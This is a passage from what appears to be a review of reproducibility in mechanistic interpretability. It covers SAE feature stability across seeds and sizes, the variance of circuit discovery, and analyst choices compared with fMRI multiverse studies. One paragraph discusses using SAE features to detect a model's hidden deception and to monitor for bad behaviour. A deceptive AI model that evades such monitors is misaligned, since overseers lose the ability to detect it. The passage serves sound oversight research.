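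A feature with matches in 76 of the other 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.80. The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if its probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable. The distribution has peaks at both ends, but more than a third of the features lie between the two cutoffs. These features must return in roughly 60% of runs on average for the overall average to be 0.75.

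The same comparison covered other SAE types. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that an SAE's reconstruction accounts for.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
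| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but gave the least accurate reconstructions. But accuracy doesn't fully determine stability. The SAEs in the last TopK and JumpReLU rows had the same explained variance, yet the TopK SAE had three times as many unstable features.

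When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. This share also varied widely between models, layers and dictionary sizes. It was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 and 46.8% in one layer of Pythia-160M with a larger dictionary.

Lim and colleagues found an even stronger effect of the number of active features. Across three seeds on the smaller Pythia-70M, 64% of features had a match in both other SAEs when 64 were active at a time, but only 3% did when 256 were. Most features in the SAEs with 256 active had stopped firing, but even among those still in use, only about 16% were stable. The amount of training text also mattered. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can work well with much less data than it needs to learn the same features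 each time, so good reconstruction doesn't show that its features are reproducible.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single SAE. Using six simple statistics, such as how often a feature fires, they ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions returned more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable because every training run should be forced to find them.

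### What the unstable features do

If unstable features contributed much to reconstructing activations, an SAE's description of a model would depend heavily on its seed. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing features from the reconstruction. Unstable features fire on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched each randomly chosen group of stable features with a group of unstable features four times as large.

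Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing the smaller groups of stable features reduced it substantially. When the altered reconstructions were fed back into GPT-2, removing the stable features also harmed next-token prediction far more than removing the unstable ones.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. In explanations written by an AI model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature fired on words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one fired on "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy.

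The features that carry most of the signal tend to return, which is reassuring for a researcher studying how a model handles ordinary text. The result offers less reassurance about rare behaviour, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects over ordinary text. A feature that fires only in unusual situations would contribute almost nothing to that average, however important it was when it fired.

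### The same space, different directions

An unstable feature may fail to return because the next SAE missed that part of the activations or because it described the same part with different directions. A small example shows how the second can happen. Suppose one SAE finds the four axes of a four-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

Another seed leads to these four directions:

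(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

The directions in the second set are also perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The cosine between any direction in the first set and any in the second is ½ or −½, so no feature has a match at 0.7, and the researcher would report that 0% of the features are shared. But combinations of either set can produce every point in the same space. For example, adding the four directions in the second set and halving the result gives (1, 0, 0, 0). A real SAE would also need the opposite directions, since its activations can't be negative, but adding them would not raise any cosine between the two sets above ½.

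Training for sparsity is supposed to select the description that uses fewer features. The point (1, 0, 0, 0) needs one feature from the first set but four from the second, so an SAE trained on many points like it should learn the first set. The opposite is true of (½, ½, ½, ½), which needs four features from the first set and one from the second. If the model's activations contain both kinds of point equally often, neither description is sparser overall, and the random seed may determine which one the SAE learns.

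Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. The leading directions of the space spanned by one SAE's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other SAEs well. The unstable features occupied about 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for an equal number of stable features.

They also built an artificial dataset with known true features. Eighty of these could point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space, while another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The features they learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself far better than chance.

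The artificial data show that crowding many features into a small space is enough to make them unstable. The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker, because 59–65% of 768 dimensions is about 450 to 500, and a random direction would lie mostly inside a space that large. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results do not prove that crowding causes every unstable feature.

Lim and colleagues considered whether the same mechanism could produce false matches, with a feature counting as stable only because some direction in a crowded region was close enough to it. The activation correlations of 0.90 are evidence against this, but they come from matched features, so they don't explain why the other features had no match.

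The effects of features may also be more consistent than the features themselves. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics. When they retrained the SAE on the same network, only 1–2% of features had a match above 0.7. But they report that removing the features most closely tied to physical quantities had similarly localised effects across separately trained networks, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of six equations. Their results table gives larger spreads, of 0.11 to 0.33, though it also averages over different physical quantities, so the claim needs a clearer test.

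### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features. They added features one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768, both trained on GPT-2. A feature carried information the smaller SAE had lacked if adding it improved reconstruction, and duplicated information already there if it made reconstruction worse.

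Features from the larger dictionary tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. These 657 novel features made up 43% of the larger dictionary, and adding them all reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

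The remaining features overlapped with those in the smaller SAE but often divided the information differently. Some were narrower versions of a broad feature, and others combined several features. Leask and colleagues explain the combined features with an example of coloured shapes. A small SAE might learn one feature for each of three colours and three shapes, and represent a blue square with two features. An SAE with nine features can learn one for each combination and represent the blue square with only one. Training favours this because it activates fewer features, even though "blue square" is not a more basic concept than "blue" or "square".

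To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. An AI model shown only the explanations of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so they missed much of what distinguished the original features.

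A feature can return in every seed retest because the researcher keeps choosing the same dictionary size, which limits what a good retest can establish. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had matches between SAEs of equal size, but doubling the size of the smallest dictionary added hundreds of features with no counterpart in the original. They suggest trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task, much as an fMRI analyst decides how finely to divide the cortex into regions.

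### The case for making consistency a goal

Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) thought this too pessimistic and argued in *Position* that researchers should measure consistency routinely and design SAEs to improve it. If features change with every training run, other researchers can't easily replicate a finding about one of them, and someone has to relabel the whole dictionary. Consistency also matters when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the results, since outsiders can't check the features against the data.

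Their proposed measure is the average absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries with n features each:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here bᵢ is the feature paired with aᵢ. The abbreviation stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. In the four-dimensional example, this coefficient would be 0.5, while the share of matches above 0.7 would be zero, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

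Song and colleagues reached a consistency score of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is a best case, because they tried a range of settings for each SAE type and kept the most consistent one. Features that fired more often were also more consistent. The average cosine between a feature and its counterpart was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. When an AI model rated how similar the explanations of paired features were, pairs with high cosines averaged 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest.

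Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues observed that their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the average. The studies also used different models, settings and measures, and none of them shows which type is more consistent in general.

Song and colleagues also answer several objections. Some researchers think that useful interpretations don't need perfectly consistent features. Song and colleagues agree for early exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety should be supported by measurements of stability. Other researchers would rather study circuits than individual features. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is hard to verify if it is built from features that change between runs. Both replies are persuasive, though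 the second applies only to circuits built from SAE features.

One of their own experiments shows why consistency should not be the only goal. They trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had 80 true ones. Each SAE recovered the true features well, scoring 0.95, but two SAEs scored only 0.77 when compared with each other because they used their spare features differently. SAEs can therefore be accurate without being consistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an SAE may repeat the same mistake each time it is retrained.

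Researchers can also raise consistency directly, either by pooling features from several runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, or by penalising large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalised large weights in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, but most of their features stopped working.

### How far the ICC applies

To compute an intraclass correlation (ICC), a researcher must know which scores belong together. In an fMRI study, each volunteer is the same person in both sessions, however different the two scans look. When an SAE is retrained, nothing identifies a feature in one run with a feature in the other, so the researcher has to match them by similarity. Agreement is then measured only on the features that were similar enough to match, which makes it look too high. Reliability looked too high for the same reason in the fMRI studies that reported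 only ICCs above some threshold.

The ICC works well for features that do match. A researcher could score the same prompts with a feature and its counterpart from another seed, treat the prompts as the volunteers, and compare the differences between prompts with the differences between seeds. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90, which is close to this kind of reliability. At that level, a true correlation of 0.3 with a perfectly measured property would shrink only to 0.28, compared with 0.19 at the average reliability of task fMRI.

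How often a feature reappears is different from how reliably it measures something. A feature that returns in 30% of runs may be very precise whenever it appears, so 0.30 is not its reliability. No formula can correct a correlation for a feature that is missing. A high reappearance probability also does not guarantee a high ICC, since a feature could return from every seed and still fail to rank versions of a model, as the deception probe discussed earlier did.

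The random seed used to train an SAE matters when a researcher uses the dictionary to say what a model contains, and especially to claim that something is absent. In the nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M, about a third of the features in each dictionary appeared in none of the others, so failing to find a deception feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has none. The seed matters less to a company that monitors a model with one fixed SAE, because the same activations always get the same scores and the company can test directly whether those scores predict bad behaviour.

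## How circuits change with the sample of prompts

A circuit usually consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens, MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and the connections between them. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these parts stay the same from one analysis to the next. But researchers choose which parts belong to the circuit by testing the network on a sample of prompts, and a different sample can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is therefore an estimate, and that researchers should report how much it varies from sample to sample.

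### From prompts to a circuit

Suppose a model has to complete "Anna and Tom went to the garden. Anna gave a drink to". It should predict "Tom". The researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one, in which an unrelated name replaces the second "Anna", and picks a metric M, such as the model's score for "Tom" minus its score for "Anna". The effect of a connection e on prompt i is the drop in M when that connection alone carries its activation from the corrupted prompt:

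Δₑ(i) = M(clean prompt i) − M(clean prompt i with e corrupted)

An exact measurement takes a separate run of the model for each connection on each prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 connections in Pythia-410M, so a sample of 1,000 prompts would take about 80 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a shortcut that estimates the effects of all connections on a prompt at once. It uses the gradient ∂M/∂aₑ, the rate at which the metric changes with the connection's activation aₑ:

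EAP: Δₑ ≈ (aₑ,clean − aₑ,corrupted) · ∂M/∂aₑ

This is a straight-line estimate, so it goes wrong when the gradient changes between the corrupted and the clean activation. A refinement called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, moves the input from corrupted to clean in K small steps and uses the average gradient:

EAP-IG: Δₑ ≈ (aₑ,clean − aₑ,corrupted) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂M/∂aₑ at step k

The researcher then averages each connection's effect over the n prompts in the sample:

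sₑ = (1/n) Σᵢ Δₑ(i)

The connections with the largest average effects, positive or negative, become the circuit. This cut-off, like the threshold in a brain map, can turn a small change in scores into a visible change in the result. Suppose connections A and B have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.096, and each effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean. If the two vary independently, B will outrank A in about 28% of samples of 100 prompts. When the circuit can include only one of them, two researchers with nearly identical scores may publish different circuits. With 1,000 prompts the figure falls to about 3%, but a network with tens of thousands of connections can have many such near-ties.

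The circuit also has to connect the input to the output. Méloux and colleagues started with the 30 highest-scoring connections and added more in order of score until they had a complete path. If a connection on that path drops in the ranking, the circuit must also include every connection ranked above it.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 and found that a connection's effect could vary markedly from prompt to prompt. EAP, which approximates these effects, gave scores that were smaller on average but varied more relative to their mean, so the approximation adds further instability.

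They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were name completion, as in the example above, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a plausible end year for an event. They varied the prompts in three ways. In a bootstrap, they drew prompts at random from the existing dataset, allowing repeats. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, J. If two circuits are the same size, the share of connections they have in common is:

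shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

A Jaccard index of 0.561 means that the circuits share about 72% of their connections. Two circuits of 20 connections each, drawn at random from a network with tens of thousands, would almost never share any.

The last two columns of the table below are averages over only the five combinations of model and task that Méloux and colleagues tested in all three ways. This leaves out subject-verb agreement, whose prompts they did not paraphrase. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the whole model gave different answers.

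| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard | Shared connections, if equal in size | Mean Jaccard, five common tests | Circuit error, five common tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 89% | 0.80 | 0.15 |

It is odd that circuits were less stable in the bootstrap test, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size from the same source. For name completion in the base version of Llama, circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the prompts in the two tests probably differed in some other way. If so, the difference between 0.561 and 0.790 does not show that resampling disturbs circuits more than new data does.

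Llama's circuits were less stable than GPT-2's. Under the bootstrap, the mean Jaccard index for name completion was 0.67 in GPT-2, 0.39 in the base Llama and 0.34 in the instruction-trained version. GPT-2 scored 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but only because every resample produced the same single-connection circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery may be less stable in larger, more capable models. The evidence for this is limited because many of the Llama circuits failed to reproduce the model's behaviour. They disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts for name completion and three quarters or more for subject-verb agreement. When a circuit fails in this way, its instability may be due more to the search than to the model.

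Makou and colleagues found a similar weakness in EAP-IG. In four of their five models, the circuits it found recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy on a copying task. A slower method, which removes connections one at a time and checks the output, recovered 79–99% with circuits of the same size.

The size of a circuit also affects the Jaccard index. If two circuits of six connections differ in one, their index is 5/7, or 0.71. A difference in size lowers it further. When Méloux and colleagues changed the scoring method for the base Llama, one name-completion circuit had 448 connections and the reference circuit had 7. The index was 0.016, the highest value possible for those sizes, so the large circuit contained all of the small one.

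Other settings produced substantially different circuits. For the end-year task in the instruction-trained Llama, one circuit of 10 connections shared only 3 with the reference circuit of 28, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Their errors were almost the same, 0.20 and 0.19, so a researcher could not have chosen between them on accuracy. These tests changed one setting at a time. Testing every combination of settings raises a wider problem about analysts' choices.

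### A more stable score

If part of the instability comes from the approximation, a better approximation should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose one called CEAP, for conductance-based EAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, as if the activation had moved by the same amount at every step. CEAP uses the amount it actually moved:

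CEAP: Δₑ ≈ Σₖ (∂M/∂aₑ at step k) · (change in aₑ during step k)

In an example based on their proof, a connection's activation rises by ⅓, then 1, then ⅓ as the input moves from corrupted to clean in three equal steps. The output rises by the same amount as the activation in the first and last steps and doesn't change in the middle one, so the connection's true effect is ⅔. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation, 5/3, by the average gradient, ⅔, and gets about 1.11. CEAP adds the effects of the three steps, ⅓ + 0 + ⅓, and gets ⅔. If both methods correctly measure a second connection with a true effect of 1, EAP-IG wrongly ranks the first connection above it.

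Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks connections correctly when their contributions simply add up, and that EAP-IG sometimes does not. Contributions also interact in a real network, so the proof does not guarantee that CEAP will find a correct circuit there.

The stability test compared, in pairs, the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. It was run on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, with one sentence template at a time. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, so its advantage is mainly repeatability.

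### Rewording the prompts

CEAP did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates, and identified a circuit for each one separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in other tasks.

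In one case they applied the circuit found for one prompt to another prompt. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 connections and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, with 164 connections in common. On the second prompt, the model still gave the correct verb form a probability 0.07 higher than the wrong form when using that prompt's own circuit, but 0.22 lower when using the first prompt's circuit.

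Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion without patching. Their method traces which earlier components cause an attention head to attend to a particular token. For name completion, the circuits for individual prompts formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended mostly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. The same heads also received different signals in different clusters, which a comparison of components alone would have missed.

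These results seem to contradict the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues even cite that earlier work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, although paraphrases gave the highest average overlap of the three tests. The designs explain much of the difference:

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit describes | The average over a dataset | One prompt |
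| Comparison | Original and paraphrased datasets | Prompts in different templates |
| Typical size | Often tens of connections or fewer | Hundreds to thousands |
| Subject-verb agreement | Not paraphrased | Many grammatical constructions |

Averaging can completely hide differences between templates. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset use connections 1–10 and the other half use connections 11–20. The circuits for any two prompts from different halves have a Jaccard index of 0. But if a researcher rewrites every prompt and keeps the two halves the same size, the averaged circuits before and after the rewrite both contain all 20 connections, so their Jaccard index is 1. Small circuits may also hide differences, since every template could share the few strongest connections.

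The templates that Wu and colleagues used for subject-verb agreement also differ in more than wording. After "The teacher from the schools", the verb has to agree with the first noun. After "The teachers that the parent", the next verb has to agree with the second. A network could reasonably handle these two cases differently. Wu and colleagues disagree. They argue that people can solve such a task with one procedure, so a model that needs several is storing redundant ones. They also argue that no researcher can ever cover all the possible templates for a task. This second point holds even if they are wrong about redundancy, and it limits how far anyone can trust an intervention that has worked only on familiar templates.

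### Measurement noise and real variation

Repeated measurements can differ because the method is noisy or because the thing measured has changed. fMRI researchers have trouble telling these apart, because the volunteer may have changed between scans. This difficulty gave rise to the dispute over whether a measure of pain needs high test-retest reliability.

With a frozen network, the researcher can separate the two by changing one thing at a time. New prompts from the same template show how much a circuit varies through sampling. If circuits from different templates differ by more than that, the template has an effect of its own. Suppose a researcher uses T randomly chosen templates with m prompts each. The variance of a connection's average effect is then:

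variance = (variance between templates) / T + (variance between prompts within a template) / (T × m)

Suppose the variance between templates is 1 and the variance within them is 4. With 2 templates and 500 prompts each, the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.004 = 0.504. With 20 templates and 50 prompts each, it is 0.05 + 0.004 = 0.054, about nine times smaller, though both samples contain 1,000 prompts. Adding more prompts to the same two templates would barely reduce the variance. Even the less variable average might not describe how the network handles any single template, just as an average brain response may not describe any single volunteer.

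*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, traced circuits in two models on three tasks and measured the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data. These circuits had a Jaccard index of 65–80%, compared with 5% or less for random connections. Rewording the instructions lowered the overlap no more than splitting the data did. But renaming the labels on the prompt's fields lowered it by a further 10 to 25 percentage points, in the worst case to about the level found between circuits for different tasks. The drop after rewording therefore looks like sampling noise, but the further drop after renaming the labels is a real effect of the format.

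Some variation comes from the way researchers score circuits. Wu and colleagues studied unfaithfulness, the gap between the circuit's effect and the full model's effect, divided by the full model's effect:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect)|

Unfaithfulness is the gap between the full model's effect and the circuit's, divided by the full model's effect. A gap of 0.20 therefore gives an unfaithfulness of 0.4 when the full model's effect is 0.50, but 20 when it is 0.01. For one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 when Wu and colleagues allowed more connections. Across prompts, the most extreme values mostly occurred where the full model's effect was near zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of this variation is harmless, because it comes from dividing by a small number.

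How much a circuit changes between prompts also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using six tasks and five models. They kept the top 10% of parts for each prompt and defined the task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half the prompts. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

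The larger parts reappeared so often across samples of prompts partly because the models used them for other tasks too. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits did. The difference was much larger for circuits made of single neurons. A researcher who reports only how often a circuit's parts reappear could therefore mistake general-purpose parts for a mechanism specific to one task.

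### Different connections, same computation

Even a real difference between two circuits doesn't show that the network computes the answer in two ways. Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and the model has to predict D. They kept the format fixed and changed only how common the words were in the model's training text. In each of five Pythia models, they extracted circuits for four levels of word frequency and for a mixture, using three fresh samples of each, for a total of 75 circuits.

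The circuits varied a lot even when the word frequency stayed the same. The mean Jaccard index between repeated extractions fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. It was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower between circuits extracted at different frequency levels. This gap was statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency influenced which connections the method selected, but much less than the choice of sample did.

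To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on prompts it had not come from. A circuit's accuracy on another sample at the same word frequency was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample. In the largest model, connections that seemed to specialise in rare words also helped almost as much with common ones. When the researchers added the connections found at only one frequency level to the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy rose by 0.756 on prompts from that level and by 0.733 on prompts from the others.

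By itself, the strict core recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. If either of two connections can do the same job, the search may remove one and keep the other, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

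A finding of no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. They confirmed in six networks that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and their method detected the difference in both structure and function. For word frequency, however, the smallest accuracy difference the method could reliably detect was about 0.013 to 0.026, and it did not examine single features or separate token positions.

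These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, because changing how common the words are does not change a prompt's grammar. The agreement circuit that favoured the wrong verb on another template is evidence of a difference in function, but this evidence comes from only one pair of prompts. Testing the circuits from each template on all the others would show how often such failures occur and which templates the network handles in the same way despite using different connections.

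## How much the analyst's choices decide the result

Two researchers who study the same network with the same prompts may publish different circuits, because each has to choose a scoring method, a cut-off and several other settings. Méloux and colleagues got different circuits when they changed one setting at a time. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Researchers can defend these choices but rarely make them in advance. They include when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. In roughly 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found that some researchers discarded reaction times above one second as too slow, while others allowed up to five seconds.

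### How a single honest test can mislead

When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold still gives a significant result 5% of the time. If a researcher runs J independent tests and reports the best one, the chance of a false positive rises to:

1 − 0.95^J

For three tests this is 14%. Alternative analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real increase per test is smaller. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no effect and 20 people per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a significant result.

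| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Include gender in the analysis, or leave it out | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which 20 students heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). Simmons and colleagues got this result, which the song could not have caused, by using the same kinds of flexibility without disclosing them.

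A researcher who runs only one analysis can still report the wrong error rate, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the analytic choices. The stated error rate is correct if the researcher fixed φ beforehand. If φ depends on y, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)), and the stated rate is wrong because other data would have led the same researcher to a different test.

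In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. The researcher could explain a pattern that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. Suppose the researcher looks at the data, sees a clearer pattern among men and tests only the men. If there is no real effect, choosing the group this way gives a significant result whenever either group's test would have, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. That is almost double the 5% false positive rate of a single test chosen in advance, even though the researcher has hidden nothing.

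### One brain dataset, 34,560 maps

An fMRI analysis involves many such choices. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, Carp (2012) took existing scans of 13 people who had to hold back a movement when they saw a signal. Carp picked ten steps of the analysis and two to four common options for each, such as how much to blur the images and how to correct for head movement. These options combine into 6,912 pipelines, or complete sequences of steps. Five ways of setting the statistical threshold brought the total to 34,560 brain maps. Researchers now use the term multiverse analysis for running every defensible combination and reporting the spread of results.

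The share of brain voxels that were significantly active ranged from 0 to 26.3%, with a median of 4.6%. Over 90% of voxels were active in at least one map, and none was active in all of them. By choosing the analysis, a researcher could have found activity almost anywhere in the brain, or found none in a particular place. The choice of thresholding method had a large effect. All five methods aimed for a 5% error rate, though they define error differently, and the median share of active voxels ranged from 0.16% with the strictest to 12.8% with the most lenient.

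But the main finding of the original study largely held up. Parts of the right inferior frontal gyrus, which earlier research had linked to stopping an action, were active in up to 77% of the maps. The exact location was much less certain, as the strongest activation in the left hemisphere fell in 672 places. A multiverse analysis can therefore support a broad claim that a region responds without supporting a precise claim about where or how strongly it responds.

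Carp points out that flexibility produces false positives only when researchers report their analyses selectively. They may do this without noticing, for instance by adjusting the settings until a result agrees with earlier studies.

### Seventy teams, nine hypotheses

Carp gave every pipeline equal weight, including combinations that few laboratories would use. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) let researchers choose their own pipelines. They gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions about money. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its normal methods. No two teams analysed the data the same way.

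The last column of the table is the probability that two randomly chosen teams gave different answers, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Hypotheses | Teams that found a significant result | Pairs of teams that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.3% | 27% |
| Five | 21.4% to 37.1% | 34% to 47% |
| Three | 5.7% | 11% |

The teams' maps agreed better before thresholding. For each hypothesis, a large cluster of teams had maps with an average correlation between 0.44 and 0.85. Across all teams, the average was between 0.18 and 0.52. After thresholding, the median overlap among voxels that any team had found active was between 0.00 and 0.06.

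When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the verdicts varied about as much as before. Earlier steps in the analysis had already made the maps different enough to change a verdict. Standardising the preprocessing would probably not have removed this variation either, because teams that used a ready-made preprocessed dataset were not significantly more or less likely to report a positive result.

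Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to those of the main cluster. Four of them had used models that did not separate the response to a larger possible gain from the general response to the task. A multiverse analysis treats every pipeline as correct, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a reasonable alternative.

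The majority could also be wrong. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps statistically, they found evidence for four of the nine hypotheses. Most teams had reported no significant result for three of those four.

Researchers generally overestimated how many teams would find each effect. Before the results became public, 148 researchers traded in two prediction markets, where they could earn money by correctly estimating the share of teams that would report each effect. The average forecast was 60% among people who had analysed the data and 69% among people who had not. The actual average was no more than about 30%. Members of the analysis teams still ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 between forecasts and results.

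These 70 analyses all used the same volunteers, so they cannot show whether the choice of pipeline matters more than the choice of volunteers. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* provides data for studying both. It draws 1,000 groups of 50 people from a pool of 1,080 and analyses them with 24 pipelines.

### The matching choices in a network

Interpretability researchers face a similar list of decisions. Several concern ablation, which means replacing a component's activation to remove its contribution.

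| Choice | Common options | Rough counterpart in fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation method | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt | Baseline |
| Corrupted input | Change one name, change every name, change the order | Control condition |
| Metric | Difference between two answers' scores, accuracy, change in all predictions | Test statistic |
| Cut-off | Number of connections to keep | Significance threshold |
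| Layer | Any layer or group of layers | Region of interest |
| SAE width and sparsity | Dictionary size, number of active features | How finely to divide the cortex |
| Labelling model | Any AI model that can describe a feature | Deciding what a region does |

Each way of replacing an activation has drawbacks. According to Makou and colleagues, setting it to zero can push a model far outside its normal range and cause effects unrelated to the component's role. Taking the value from another prompt avoids this but requires matched pairs of prompts. Even after choosing a method, the analyst still has to settle details. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with an average, they calculated a separate average for each position in the prompt, and had to pick a substitute for positions beyond the end of their longest corrupted prompt.

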